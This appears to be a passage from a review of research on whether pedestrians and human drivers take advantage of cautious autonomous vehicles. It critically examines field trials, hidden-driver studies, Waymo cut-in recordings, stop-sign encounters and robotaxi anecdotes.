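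Soni and Fox used the Sequential Chicken model to control the speed of a real vehicle while people walked across its path, which they describe as the first trial of its kind. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, is a small open-source car that carries one passenger. Twice a second, its software projected the pedestrian's path as a straight line, found where it crossed the car's path and calculated when each would get there. If one would clear the crossing point before the other arrived, the car drove on normally. If not, the software picked full speed or half speed at random, with the probabilities the model gives for that position, and, as in the model, it could not choose to stop.

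The vehicle's full speed was 0.2 metres per second, or 0.7 km/h. To match this, participants had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to about 3.5 times below their usual walking speed. They started 6 to 8 metres from the crossing point, so an approach that normally takes about five seconds took 15 to 20.

Soni and Fox removed pedestrians from the images used by the car's obstacle detection so that the planner wouldn't steer around them. Because this meant the obstacle detection couldn't protect anybody, a researcher rode in the car and held down a switch that cut the power to the motors when released.

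Printed instructions told participants that the vehicle drove itself and that, like a human driver, it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. They also said that the passenger would abort the crossing if a participant was in danger, in which case the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each. Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and the car would arrive so close together that one had to give way. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the car in 43%. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in 26% of the conflict states.

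The 57% figure is a poor measure of how pushy the participants were, because the procedure pulled the results towards an even split. After each crossing, the researcher moved the car's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if he had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible. A pedestrian who pushed in every time would soon face a car that started so close that it got through before he arrived.

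### A collision worth three seconds

Soni and Fox then found that the model's predictions best matched what the pedestrians did when the collision cost was 3 seconds. In other words, people yielded as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. The match was close at distances from four metres down to one. Under one metre, the model predicts that about half of pedestrians yield at each step, but almost all of them did.

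Hardly anybody would really accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds. In the simplified ten-turn game described earlier, reducing the penalty for a crash from 100 seconds to 3 raises the chance of a crash in each encounter from about one in 240 to about one in six.

Soni and Fox offer several explanations. At such a low speed, a collision was unlikely to hurt, and participants knew that the passenger could stop the car. In the model, a near miss also counts as a collision if both parties are in the same small section of their paths. The 3 seconds may therefore partly measure how much people dislike having a car come close, the mild penalty that Camara and Fox proposed as a substitute for real danger. If so, the penalty is weak, because by the *t*/*C* condition a car would have to impose it at least a third of the time to deter someone from pushing in to save one second.

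The fit also assumes that the car and the pedestrian lose the same amount in a collision, but the car's software set its loss at 100 seconds, a value based on earlier experiments. In the simplified game, a pedestrian who loses only 3 seconds in a collision, and who knows that the car plays the 100-second strategy, does best by never giving way. The participants gave way often. Either twenty crossings weren't enough for them to learn how the car behaves, or they disliked close encounters more than the estimate implies. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that future versions could adjust the car to the loss inferred for pedestrians. This would make the car more assertive, because a player with less to lose in the game yields less often.

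The trial shows that the model describes people's behaviour fairly well under these conditions. It doesn't show that playing chicken gets an AV through faster or reduces exploitation, because no participant met a car that always yielded or one with a human driver. To test that, Soni and Fox could have run the same car with a policy of always slowing down, kept the starting positions fixed and compared how long the car took to get past.

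The passenger made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The people involved all said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and wouldn't have behaved so aggressively if nobody had been there to stop the car. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these people seem to have been curious rather than in a hurry. But they relied on the passenger, the one part of the system certain to yield, and ignored the risk that the car would keep going. A commercial AV could have the same weakness if its planner sometimes doesn't give way but a safety shield behind it always brakes, because anyone who knows about the shield can ignore the planner.

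### Drivers dressed as car seats

In a hidden-driver study, the car looks driverless but a concealed person controls it. For *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore, Currano and colleagues fitted ordinary cars with fake laser sensors and signs saying "Driverless Vehicle", and hid the driver under a car-seat costume. Interviews suggested that pedestrians generally believed the cars were driverless.

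The researchers saw ten cases of griefing, ranging from playful to aggressive, in five studies over four years in three countries. They borrowed the word from online gaming, where it means harassing other players. They preferred it to "bullying" because not everyone who interfered with the car meant to be violent or demeaning. Any of this behaviour could still be a problem for developers if it delays the car.

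We can't calculate a rate from the ten cases because we don't know how many people the cars passed. If each of the five studies observed 130 pedestrians, about one in 65 griefed the car. If each observed 2,000, it was one in 1,000. Either rate could matter for a robotaxi that passes several thousand pedestrians a day, but the first would make some streets almost unusable. The cars were also a novelty, and Moore and colleagues say it is unclear how long the behaviour would take to subside. Their longer paper of the same title proposes design principles as remedies, but they describe these as speculative and have not shown that any of them work.

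We also can't tell from these cases whether the cars' caution mattered. A person was driving and may have braked just as he would have in his own car. The griefers were reacting to a car that seemed empty, and they might have done the same to a driverless car that drove aggressively, at least until they became afraid of it.

Most people react less dramatically to a car that appears driverless. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a hidden-driver study with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and compares the results with earlier data from the United States and Mexico. The Dutch pedestrians changed their behaviour around the car. Groups looked at it longer than lone pedestrians did, but with an ordinary car, lone pedestrians looked longer. Looking longer doesn't hinder the car, so this is behavioural adaptation rather than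 exploitation.

Pedestrians also reacted calmly in an earlier hidden-driver study by Rothenbücher and colleagues. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) reports that they noticed nobody seemed to be driving and coped surprisingly well. It also describes a Swedish study in which 13 people met a car with a dummy steering wheel and a passenger posing as the driver. They were more careful when the car appeared to be driving itself. Everyone was willing to cross after making eye contact with the "driver", but most were not when he was reading a newspaper or on the phone, or when the seat was empty.

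### Stepping back from the kerb

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues ran an experiment on a closed road at Delft University of Technology with 24 young students. They measured the critical gap, the shortest gap in traffic that a person will accept when crossing. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round when a white Toyota Prius was 70 metres away, and walked to the kerb. Because the ethics committees did not allow anyone to step into the road, participants took a step back at the last moment when they would still have crossed.

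In four of the five conditions, the passenger drove the car with a joystick while another person sat behind the wheel. In one of these, the person behind the wheel read a newspaper. In two others, he ignored the pedestrian, and the car had "self-driving" signs either on its roof or on its bonnet and door. In the fourth, he acted like a normal driver in a car without signs. In the fifth, he drove the car himself.

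The average critical gap was between 7.0 and 7.7 seconds in all four joystick conditions, with no significant differences. Pedestrians accepted a gap about 0.2 seconds shorter when the joystick car had a roof sign than when it looked ordinary, and 0.2 seconds longer when it had signs on the bonnet and door.

In the fifth condition, where the car was driven manually, pedestrians accepted gaps that were nearly the same in metres as those in front of the "AVs". In seconds, the gaps were about 5.6 for the manually driven car and one and a half to two seconds longer for the "AVs". That difference could mislead a reader, because the "AVs" were driven with a joystick that was hard to use and made them slower. When people stepped back, the manually driven car was travelling at about 16 km/h and the "AVs" at about 12.

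The finding of no difference has several weaknesses. Nobody told the participants that an AV would be involved. Of the 20 whose recorded answers were audible over the wind, nine thought that the car had driven itself at least some of the time, nine thought that a person had driven it every time and two were unsure. In almost every run, participants stepped back before the car began to slow down, so whether it later stopped for them could not have affected their decision. A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. If the difference in each person's gap between two conditions had a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a study of 24 people would measure the average difference only to within about 0.6 seconds.

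Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out, leaving the average gap unchanged even if a few people let the car come closer. Of the 14 participants who said the signs had influenced them, seven had felt less safe, more doubtful or more careful, while three had expected the car to stop for them. One participant said he let the car come closer when its driver was reading the newspaper, because he assumed it was an AV that would always yield.

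### Telling drivers that the car avoids risks

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested drivers instead of pedestrians. (This is not the Soni who led the chicken trial.) Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. The same professional driver always drove the Prius, at the same planned speeds. When it was meant to look like an AV, it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see.

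This design avoids the speed problem of the pedestrian study, because the two versions of the car differed almost only in appearance. The participants also knew which was which. The researchers showed them photographs beforehand, and all of them said afterwards that they could tell the two apart.

Each run had three parts. First, the Prius approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited in a car park beside the road. He lowered his hand to mark the last moment at which he would have pulled out in front of it. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometre. Finally, it slowed down and he could overtake.

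Before the last three runs with the AV, about half the participants read a short text saying that the car "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely" and could predict what others would do. The rest read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations. Of the trials with physical vehicles, this one comes closest to testing whether people take advantage of an AV because they believe it is cautious.

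Drivers indicated significantly smaller critical gaps for the AV than for the ordinary car (p = 0.001). After nine of the drivers read that the AV avoided risks, their average gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. The average for the eight who read the warning hardly changed, going from 6.7 seconds to 6.5, which makes it less likely that practice alone caused the first group's fall.

Even so, this is weak evidence that the information caused the fall. The group that read the reassuring text started with much larger gaps, which could fall further, and its average gap was still the larger one afterwards. That group's result was only just significant (p = 0.042). Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since they had seen pictures explaining the difference between the cars and then read a statement about the AV's caution shortly before showing their next gap. Soni and colleagues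 also report a *Z* score of 5.2 for a test comparing the AV before any information with the ordinary car. With 18 people, that test can't give a score above about 3.7, so they probably treated repeated runs by the same driver as independent.

Drivers also moved back into their lane closer to the AV after overtaking it. The average headway, the time between the two cars, was 1.7 seconds before drivers had read anything about the AV and 1.3 seconds after they had read that it avoided risks. At 40 km/h, this means the gap shrank from about 19 metres to 14.

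The pattern across all measurements is more persuasive than either result alone. A driver who pulls out in front of the AV, or moves back in after overtaking it, depends on it to keep its distance, whereas a driver following it or alongside it controls the distance himself. Soni and colleagues found no significant difference in following distance, the sideways gap during overtaking or overtaking speed. General curiosity or distrust would probably have affected these too.

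### Would the AV have lost anything?

The smaller gaps would hardly have disadvantaged the AV. At 40 km/h, a gap of 7.6 seconds is about 84 metres. A driver who takes two seconds to get into the lane and then accelerates at 2 m/s² to 40 km/h ends up about 30 metres ahead of the AV, which has not had to brake. The AV needs only about 16 metres under the following-distance rule, with the braking values used earlier (4 m/s² for the AV and 8 m/s² for the car in front).

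It is less clear whether moving in 14 metres ahead of the AV after overtaking counts as exploitation. If the overtaking driver is doing 50 km/h, the same rule requires the AV to keep about 12 metres behind him, so it still doesn't need to brake. If he slows to 40 km/h straight away, the required gap rises to about 16 metres and the AV has to brake. This behaviour could therefore become exploitation, but most of what the trial measured was drivers adapting to a car they expected to be careful.

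Such adaptation could even be useful, because it could shorten waits at junctions. If the main road carried only AVs, passing at random at a rate of 600 an hour, reducing the critical gap from 8.8 seconds to 7.6 would cut the average wait on the side road from about 11 seconds to 8. Soni and colleagues recommend building their findings into traffic simulations. Reddy, Raju and colleagues have since studied gap acceptance in mixed traffic at junctions like this, where a side road meets a main road with priority, in *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency* (2025).

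### Following a real AV

Soni and colleagues also summarise three earlier field tests of how people drive behind an AV. In the United States, Rahmati and colleagues (2019) had nine people follow an AV and a human-driven vehicle. They followed the AV more closely and more smoothly. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) also tested nine people in the United States, and found slightly shorter headways and steadier driving behind the AV. In China, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers. Those who believed in the technology followed the AV more closely, sceptics kept further back, and those with neutral views treated the AV and a human-driven vehicle alike.

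A driver who follows an AV closely doesn't take priority from it or make it brake, and may find it easier to follow because it drives smoothly. If drivers respond to smoothness, that could also explain why Soni and colleagues found no difference in following distance when the same person drove both versions of the car. Half of their participants stayed further behind the "AV" and half stayed closer. They suggest that the simple test road and their measuring equipment could also explain the result. Each satellite receiver was accurate only to 4 metres, about 0.3 seconds of travel at the speeds involved, so a slight change would have been hard to detect.

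### Why the results disagree

The measurements from the two Delft experiments are the most comparable because both are critical gaps in front of a Prius driven by a person. For pedestrians, the table compares the gaps for the car with "self-driving" signs with those for the joystick-driven car that looked ordinary. For drivers, it compares the gaps for the "AV" before and after they read about it.

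| People tested | Information about the car | Change in critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pedestrians (Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues) | None | From 0.2 s shorter to 0.2 s longer |
| 9 drivers (Soni and colleagues) | It avoids risks | 1.2 s shorter |
| 8 drivers (same study) | It sometimes fails to detect things | 0.2 s shorter |

The information given to the drivers is probably one reason for the difference. A sign on the roof identifies the car as an AV, but people still have to guess how it will behave, and their guesses were opposite. Drivers who had read that the car avoided risks had a reason to expect it to keep them safe. This explanation also fits the virtual street experiment, in which most people stepped out in front of AVs after learning that AVs always stop.

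It can't be the only reason, because the drivers indicated smaller gaps for the AV before they read anything about its behaviour. They were sitting in cars, so a mistake would have put them in much less danger than a pedestrian. They also knew for certain which version of the car was coming, while many of the pedestrians never believed the car drove itself. In an online study with 101 people, Li and colleagues found that noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of whether people believed a car was autonomous. In both Delft experiments, somebody was visible behind the wheel. Soni and colleagues' participants gave this as a reason for ignoring the warning about the AV, since the driver could take over if anything went wrong.

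Repeated encounters also affected the two groups differently. When drivers had to follow the AV for a while before overtaking, they moved back in closer to it in later runs. The pedestrians' critical gaps grew slightly over their 20 runs. But neither group could learn much from the car's behavior, because in one experiment the same man drove both versions in the same way, and in the other the car stopped in half the runs regardless of its signs. If the AV had braked earlier than a human driver, participants could have discovered this and exploited it.

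## Recorded traffic: do people drive and walk differently around AVs?

Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people behave when the risks are real and they usually don't know they are being studied. But drivers aren't randomly assigned to meet an AV or a human-driven car, so the encounters may differ in many ways besides the type of car.

Most of the recordings come from AVs themselves. An AV's sensors track the vehicles around it, so a single clip can show one driver moving in front of the AV and another moving in front of a human-driven car on the same road. Researchers often use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of about 104,000 short clips from six American cities. It gives each vehicle's position ten times a second.

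### Cut-ins in Waymo's recordings

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, posted May 2026) used these clips to test whether drivers leave less room when they cut in front of an AV. The study kept 25,906 clips, each 9.1 seconds long, in which the AV drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds in a row.

A program then searched for vehicles that crossed from the next lane into the lane of a target, which was either Waymo's car or any other vehicle within 75 metres of it. The vehicle changing lanes could not be a parked one and had to be moving at 2 m/s or more, with a sideways speed that reached 0.3 m/s. The lane change had to last between 0.5 and 6 seconds. When the vehicle entered the lane, its front bumper had to be within 25 metres of the target. It had to finish ahead of the target and within 1.5 metres of the centre of the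 target's lane.

| | In front of the AV | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the target | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
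| Median drop in the target's speed over the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

The gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the vehicle cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind it. Alhuraish and colleagues compared the two groups using a test that ranks the gaps and doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00000006), but it is small compared with the variation within each group. If we picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the AV would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

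The AV received more cut-ins with gaps under 10 metres (68.0% compared with 51.8%) but fewer with gaps under 5 metres. Drivers testing an AV's brakes would probably leave more of the very short gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that such short gaps don't last because the AV brakes reliably.

Drivers also cut in at higher speeds in front of the AV, and speed affects how much room people leave, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only targets travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was still smaller in front of the AV (7.51 metres across 291 cut-ins) than in front of human-driven vehicles (9.25 metres across 1,007), so the target's speed can't explain the whole difference.

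### What did the program count?

None of the eight conditions, as the paper lists them, requires the target to be the next vehicle behind the one cutting in. Suppose a driver moves in 6 metres ahead of a human-driven car that is 5 metres long, with another human-driven car 5 metres behind it. The program could count this as two cut-ins, one with a gap of 6 metres and one with a gap of 16. If the second car were an AV keeping 15 metres back, the vehicle cutting in would be too far ahead of it for the program to count a second cut-in. This error would lengthen the average gap in front of human-driven vehicles more than in front of AVs. Nearly a quarter of the 3,172 comparison events would have to be extra counts like this to explain the whole difference in medians, which seems high, but a smaller share could explain part of it.

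Measurement error may explain why human-driven targets had both more very short gaps and more long ones. The position of the AV's own front bumper is known, but the distance between two other vehicles has to be estimated, and they may be 75 metres away and partly hidden. Random errors in that estimate would spread the measured gaps in both directions, but they wouldn't explain the lower median for the AV.

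The paper also reports a median "minimum distance" of 12.10 metres for the AV, defined as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance at any time during the lane change, including the moment of entry. This minimum can't exceed the entry gap in any cut-in, so its median can't exceed the median entry gap, which is 7.58 metres. The figures for human-driven targets have the same problem, with a median minimum distance of 13.21 metres and a median entry gap of 9.57 metres. Each discrepancy is roughly a car's length, so the program may have measured the minimum between the vehicles' centres. That mistake would be harmless, but readers can't confirm it from the paper.

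The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the program's minimum of 0.5. Lane changes normally take several seconds. The program may have timed only the sideways movement from the lane boundary to within 1.5 metres of the centre, which a car drifting at 0.5 m/s would complete in about 0.6 seconds. It may also have counted tracking errors as quick lane changes. The paper's "representative" cut-in took 2.5 seconds, and the AV was catching up with the other car by the time the other car entered the lane. In 91.4% of the real cases, the AV was not catching up.

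### Room, speed and lost time

An AV may attract cut-ins simply because it leaves room for them. Waymo's car follows other vehicles at significantly longer time gaps than human drivers do, according to Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, as reported by Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*.

Alhuraish and colleagues found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven vehicles as in front of the AV. They suggest that the AV's longer following gap gave drivers fewer opportunities to cut in, but a longer gap should give them more. The difference is more likely to arise because each clip contains only one AV but may contain many human-driven vehicles, so the counts don't show whether drivers preferred to cut in front of the AV. If a typical clip contained more than four or five human-driven vehicles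 that drivers could cut in front of, then drivers cut in front of the AV more often than in front of the average human-driven vehicle.

The extra room ahead of an AV could also change how closely drivers cut in front of it. A driver who has just overtaken an AV can move in as soon as he is clear of its bumper, while between two human-driven cars he may have to wait for a space and then fit into the middle of it. But a longer space also lets a careful driver leave more room behind him, so the effect could go either way. The study records only the gaps that drivers took, and researchers would also need the gaps that drivers refused to estimate the shortest one they will accept.

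The relative speeds further weaken the case for exploitation. Alhuraish and colleagues write that drivers approached the AV at a higher "closing speed", which they take as a sign that the drivers expected it to make room. But by the paper's definition, a positive speed difference means the vehicle cutting in was faster than the target, so it was pulling away. At the median speed differences, the gap in front of the AV would grow by 1.9 metres per second and the gap in front of a human-driven vehicle by 1.1. The two gaps would be equal after 2.3 seconds. A driver who is pulling away can reasonably move in sooner, whether or not the vehicle behind is an AV. The check for speed didn't address this, because it matched the target's speed and not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

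The cut-ins also seem to have affected the AV very little. Losing 2.4 km/h over two seconds means slowing at about 0.3 m/s² on average, roughly a fifteenth of the level that United Nations rules treat as emergency braking. If the AV stayed that much slower for ten seconds, it would fall back by less than 7 metres, or about half a second at 45 km/h. Some cut-ins surely had a larger effect, but the paper doesn't report how many forced the AV to brake hard.

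Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs keep at least 2 metres of extra distance where another vehicle might change lanes. The extra distance would give an AV more time to react, but it would also lead to more cut-ins if drivers cut in because there is room.

### Old recordings of a changing car

The May 2026 version of the cut-in paper lists no journal or conference and still contains a placeholder for a funding statement. Its data are much older. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that the dataset has contained the same clips since 2021. Later versions added maps, laser scans and camera data but no new driving, so the clips mostly show how Waymo's software behaved before 2021.

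Most drivers in these clips had probably met few AVs, so the study can't show how people behave after years of sharing the road with robotaxis. Drivers may have become bolder since then, or Waymo's cars may have become harder to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the cars have changed. In January 2023, they filmed driverless robotaxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter and compared their movements with the public clips. When a traffic light turned green, the robotaxis crossed the line about 2 seconds after the car in front, sooner than any AV in the clips. A prompt start leaves other road users less room to cut in. However, the comparison rests on only seven measurements, and the city and recording method also differed.

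The clips may also hide some of the most important conflicts. Waymo's processing smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames, and Zhang and colleagues found that very short following gaps and abrupt braking are underrepresented. In the clips, human drivers setting off at a green light follow one another 0.2 to 0.6 seconds later than in an older study that used traffic cameras. Smoothing affects cut-ins in front of both AVs and human-driven vehicles, so it wouldn't necessarily create a difference between them, but it could hide hard braking by the AV.

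### Following an AV more closely

Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) used Waymo's data to compare how closely drivers follow AVs and human-driven cars. On average, drivers stayed 2.23 seconds behind AVs and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven cars, as Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) report in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*. At 50 km/h, the difference is about 2 metres.

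*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2023) also found shorter and less variable time gaps behind AVs. It combined data from Lyft's AVs with NGSIM, a separate set of traffic recordings. Its statistical model adjusted for data source, road type and time of day, but such adjustments can't remove every difference between two sets of recordings.

In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether results like these could arise without any change in people's behaviour. They examined three other possible explanations for the shorter gaps in Lyft's data: drivers may have been in different situations when they followed AVs, such as cruising instead of speeding up; AVs may vary their speed less than human drivers; and AVs may have a different driving style overall. They divided the data into comparable groups and ran simulations,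 and found that all three contributed.

The first alternative alone could produce a difference as large as the one Wen, Cui and Jian found. Suppose everybody stays 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when cruising and 3 seconds behind when speeding up. If drivers behind AVs cruise 75% of the time and drivers behind human-driven cars cruise 60% of the time, the average gaps are 2.25 and 2.40 seconds, even though every driver treats the two kinds of vehicle alike.

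The driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* measured a similar effect. Drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds 28.3% of the time when following cars and 13.2% of the time when following trucks. When automated trucks became more common, drivers spent less time at short gaps overall because they were behind a truck more often. Their behaviour behind each type of vehicle did not change significantly.

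Using Waymo's data, Lu, Tan and Zhang found in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior* that people drove more steadily behind AVs, but neither more nor less safely. They too attribute the steadiness to the AVs' smoother speed.

### Who goes first at a stop sign?

Junctions offer a better test of whether people take priority from AVs. Rahmani and colleagues studied American junctions where every approach has a stop sign, using recordings from Waymo and from 20 Lyft cars in Palo Alto. They found about 2,600 encounters in which two vehicles crossed or merged less than ten seconds apart.

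For each encounter, they measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths met and the second one arriving. They also calculated how hard the second vehicle would have to brake to stop short of that point. This is *v*²/(2*d*) for a vehicle at speed *v* and distance *d* from the point, and they took the highest value during the approach. The table shows the averages.

| Encounter | Human after human | AV after human | Human after AV |
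|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.1 s, 0.53 m/s² | 5.3 s, 0.39 m/s² | 3.8 s, 0.69 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | 4.0 s, 0.58 m/s² | 4.7 s, 0.38 m/s² | 3.4 s, 0.89 m/s² |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.7 s, 0.61 m/s² | 7.4 s, 0.65 m/s² | 3.9 s, 0.88 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | 4.6 s, 0.59 m/s² | 7.1 s, 0.54 m/s² | 3.3 s, 0.85 m/s² |

Both companies' cars waited longer than human drivers before following someone through, and Lyft's waited much longer. This delay is a drawback of caution, especially at busy junctions.

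Rahmani and colleagues go further and suggest that human drivers "bullied" Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, because Lyft's cars needed to brake harder. The evidence for this is weak. Lyft's cars needed to brake about as hard as human drivers in the same recordings, and neither of the small differences in the averages was significant. Waymo's cars needed to brake less than human drivers. All the averages are below 1 m/s², at junctions where every vehicle should be slowing for a stop sign anyway.

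Rahmani and colleagues also estimated, at each moment of the approach, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. If a human driver was due to arrive second but went first, the driver may have sped up to beat the AV. They saw this pattern more often with Lyft's cars. But the order also changes if the AV slows down while the human drives normally, so the measure can't distinguish assertive driving by the human from cautious driving by the AV.

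At crossings, the test measured a gap of 0.18 between the patterns for human drivers and Lyft's cars. The gap between human drivers and Waymo's cars was 0.13. Only the Lyft gap was statistically significant, but the two values are fairly close, so the companies differed less than the significance results suggest.

A simpler measure is how often the AV went first. The study's counts imply that Waymo's cars did so in 284 of their 474 encounters with human drivers (60%), and Lyft's in 213 of 496 (43%). If AVs and human drivers were equally likely to arrive first, Waymo's cars got more than their share of turns and Lyft's got less, which fits the idea that a more timid car loses its turn more often. But the two companies drove in different places, and the study doesn't report who reached the stop line first, which normally decides who may go. Lyft's cars may therefore have arrived second more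 often rather than lost turns that were theirs.

Human drivers behaved most differently around AVs when they went through the junction second. They followed AVs through sooner than they followed other human drivers, though for Waymo's cars at crossings the difference could be due to chance. They also braked later. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers were unsure what the AV would do, but the recordings also fit two other explanations: some drivers may have hoped until the last moment to go first, or trusted the AV to get out of the way promptly.

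### Pedestrians in the same recordings

Waymo's clips also track pedestrians and cyclists, so researchers could compare how people cross in front of AVs and human-driven cars. A cautious AV may start to slow while someone is still standing at the kerb. If that person then steps out, they may be crossing because the car is already slowing, rather than forcing it to stop. This ambiguity matters less for cut-ins. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to record who moved first, how far away the car was when the person decided to cross, and how often people in the same position waited.

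The human-driven cars are also an imperfect comparison group, because AVs recorded the data and every human-driven car in it was therefore near one. A pedestrian may step out in front of a human-driven car because the AV beside it has already stopped. If AVs make people bolder around every vehicle nearby, comparing AVs with human-driven cars in these clips would underestimate the AVs' effect.

### Exploitation or recalibration?

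Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately exploit the AV because they know it will yield. Or they may adjust to its reliable braking, perhaps without thinking about it, because a shorter gap in front of a dependable car is no more dangerous than a longer one in front of an inattentive human. The researchers call this second explanation "implicit recalibration".

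The AV has to cope with more short gaps whatever the drivers' reason for leaving them, so the emergency braking problem is the same, but the remedy depends on the reason. If drivers exploit the AV because it gives up its space, a car that holds its place more firmly should discourage them. If they have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, making it less predictable would make it dangerous for them to rely on that.

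An experiment could test whether drivers who cut in front of AVs rely only on their emergency braking or also expect them to make room. On randomly chosen days, half of a fleet's cars would slow down whenever a driver in the next lane seemed to want to move in, while the other half would hold their speed as long as this was legal and safe. All the cars would have the same emergency braking. Drivers who rely only on the brakes should accept much the same gaps in front of both groups, while drivers who expect the AV to make room should cut in less often in front of the cars that hold their speed. Drivers would have to be able to tell the two groups apart, for instance by a coloured stripe, or the company would have to use one policy throughout a district for several months.

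Reddy and colleagues used a related design in a driving simulator to separate what people believe about a car from how it drives. Each of 47 drivers followed a lead vehicle that looked like an AV or an ordinary car and drove in either an AV-like or a human-like style. Drivers' standstill distance, estimated by a fitted model, was about 1.5 metres shorter behind a car that looked like an AV, while driving style had no significant effect. This suggests that appearance alone can change behaviour, at least among people who have just learned what an AV looks like.

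This result is fragile, however. The 1.5-metre reduction applies to a car that looked like an AV but drove in a human-like style. For a car that both looked and drove like an AV, the model's estimates add up to a reduction of only about a third of a metre, although the term that makes the reduction smaller was not statistically significant. Simpler tests found no reliable differences in standstill distance between the four conditions. The drivers also could only follow the AV, so they had no way to gain from its caution.

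A road experiment would need cameras that record every vehicle equally well, such as Zhang and colleagues' helicopter camera or fixed cameras above the road. Researchers could then count the gaps that drivers refused as well as those they took, and measure the AV's lost time and hard braking. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the cut-in study would take about 310 cut-ins under each policy. In Waymo's clips, drivers cut in front of the AV about once every five and a half minutes, so a fleet could in principle collect enough in about 30 hours of driving per policy. Ordinary driving would probably take longer, because clips in which vehicles interact are overrepresented in Waymo's collection. Drivers would also need time, possibly months, to notice how each group of cars behaves.

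## Reports from robotaxi fleets

The road experiment described above would take at least 60 hours of driving. Waymo (2026) says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 15 mph, the fleet logs 60 hours every two or three minutes. If a robotaxi company has run such an experiment, it hasn't published the results. The public has only news reports of strange or alarming encounters, a few remarks by executives, and crash statistics.

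### Google's car at the four-way stop

The best-known encounter happened in 2009, during a test by the Google project that later became Waymo. According to The Truth About Cars' *Breaking the Law Is Safer When Everyone Else Is Breaking It* (2015), the car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. The New York Times reported the encounter in Richtel and Dougherty's *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (2015).

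This is close to exploitation, since the car's caution let the drivers get through sooner. But the article also points out that people bend traffic rules in small ways all the time. These drivers probably inched forward in front of one another too, and a learner driver who refused to move until everybody had stopped would also have got stuck. Nothing in the article suggests they treated the car differently because a computer was driving.

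MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015) describes a second problem from the same period. Google's cars left a safe stopping distance behind the car in front, and human drivers squeezed into the gap. Researchers later measured this behaviour in Waymo's recordings and found that it delayed the AV very little.

Google cars sometimes lost their turn to road users who weren't trying to take it. In 2015, The Robot Report carried a cyclist's account of reaching a junction just after a Google car, which had right of way. The cyclist balanced on the pedals and waited for the car to go, but it stayed still for several seconds before inching forward. An observer counting lost turns might have recorded this as bullying.

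By 2015, Google was making its cars less cautious. Fortune (2015) reported that Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be", and that planned changes included creeping forward at stop signs and pausing less often. *The Time the Google Self-Driving Car Got Pulled Over* (Brasuell, 2015) recounts how police in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car that November for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone while traffic backed up behind it.

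### Bullying, hostility and protest

Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, told a conference in 2019 that people bullied its cars. He said they felt they could be more aggressive "because we won't take a position on it, or we'll allow it". In the examples Gizmodo reports, some drivers gained time by going ahead at four-way stops when the Uber car had right of way. Other drivers tailgated it and pedestrians made gestures he called mean-spirited, without gaining anything.

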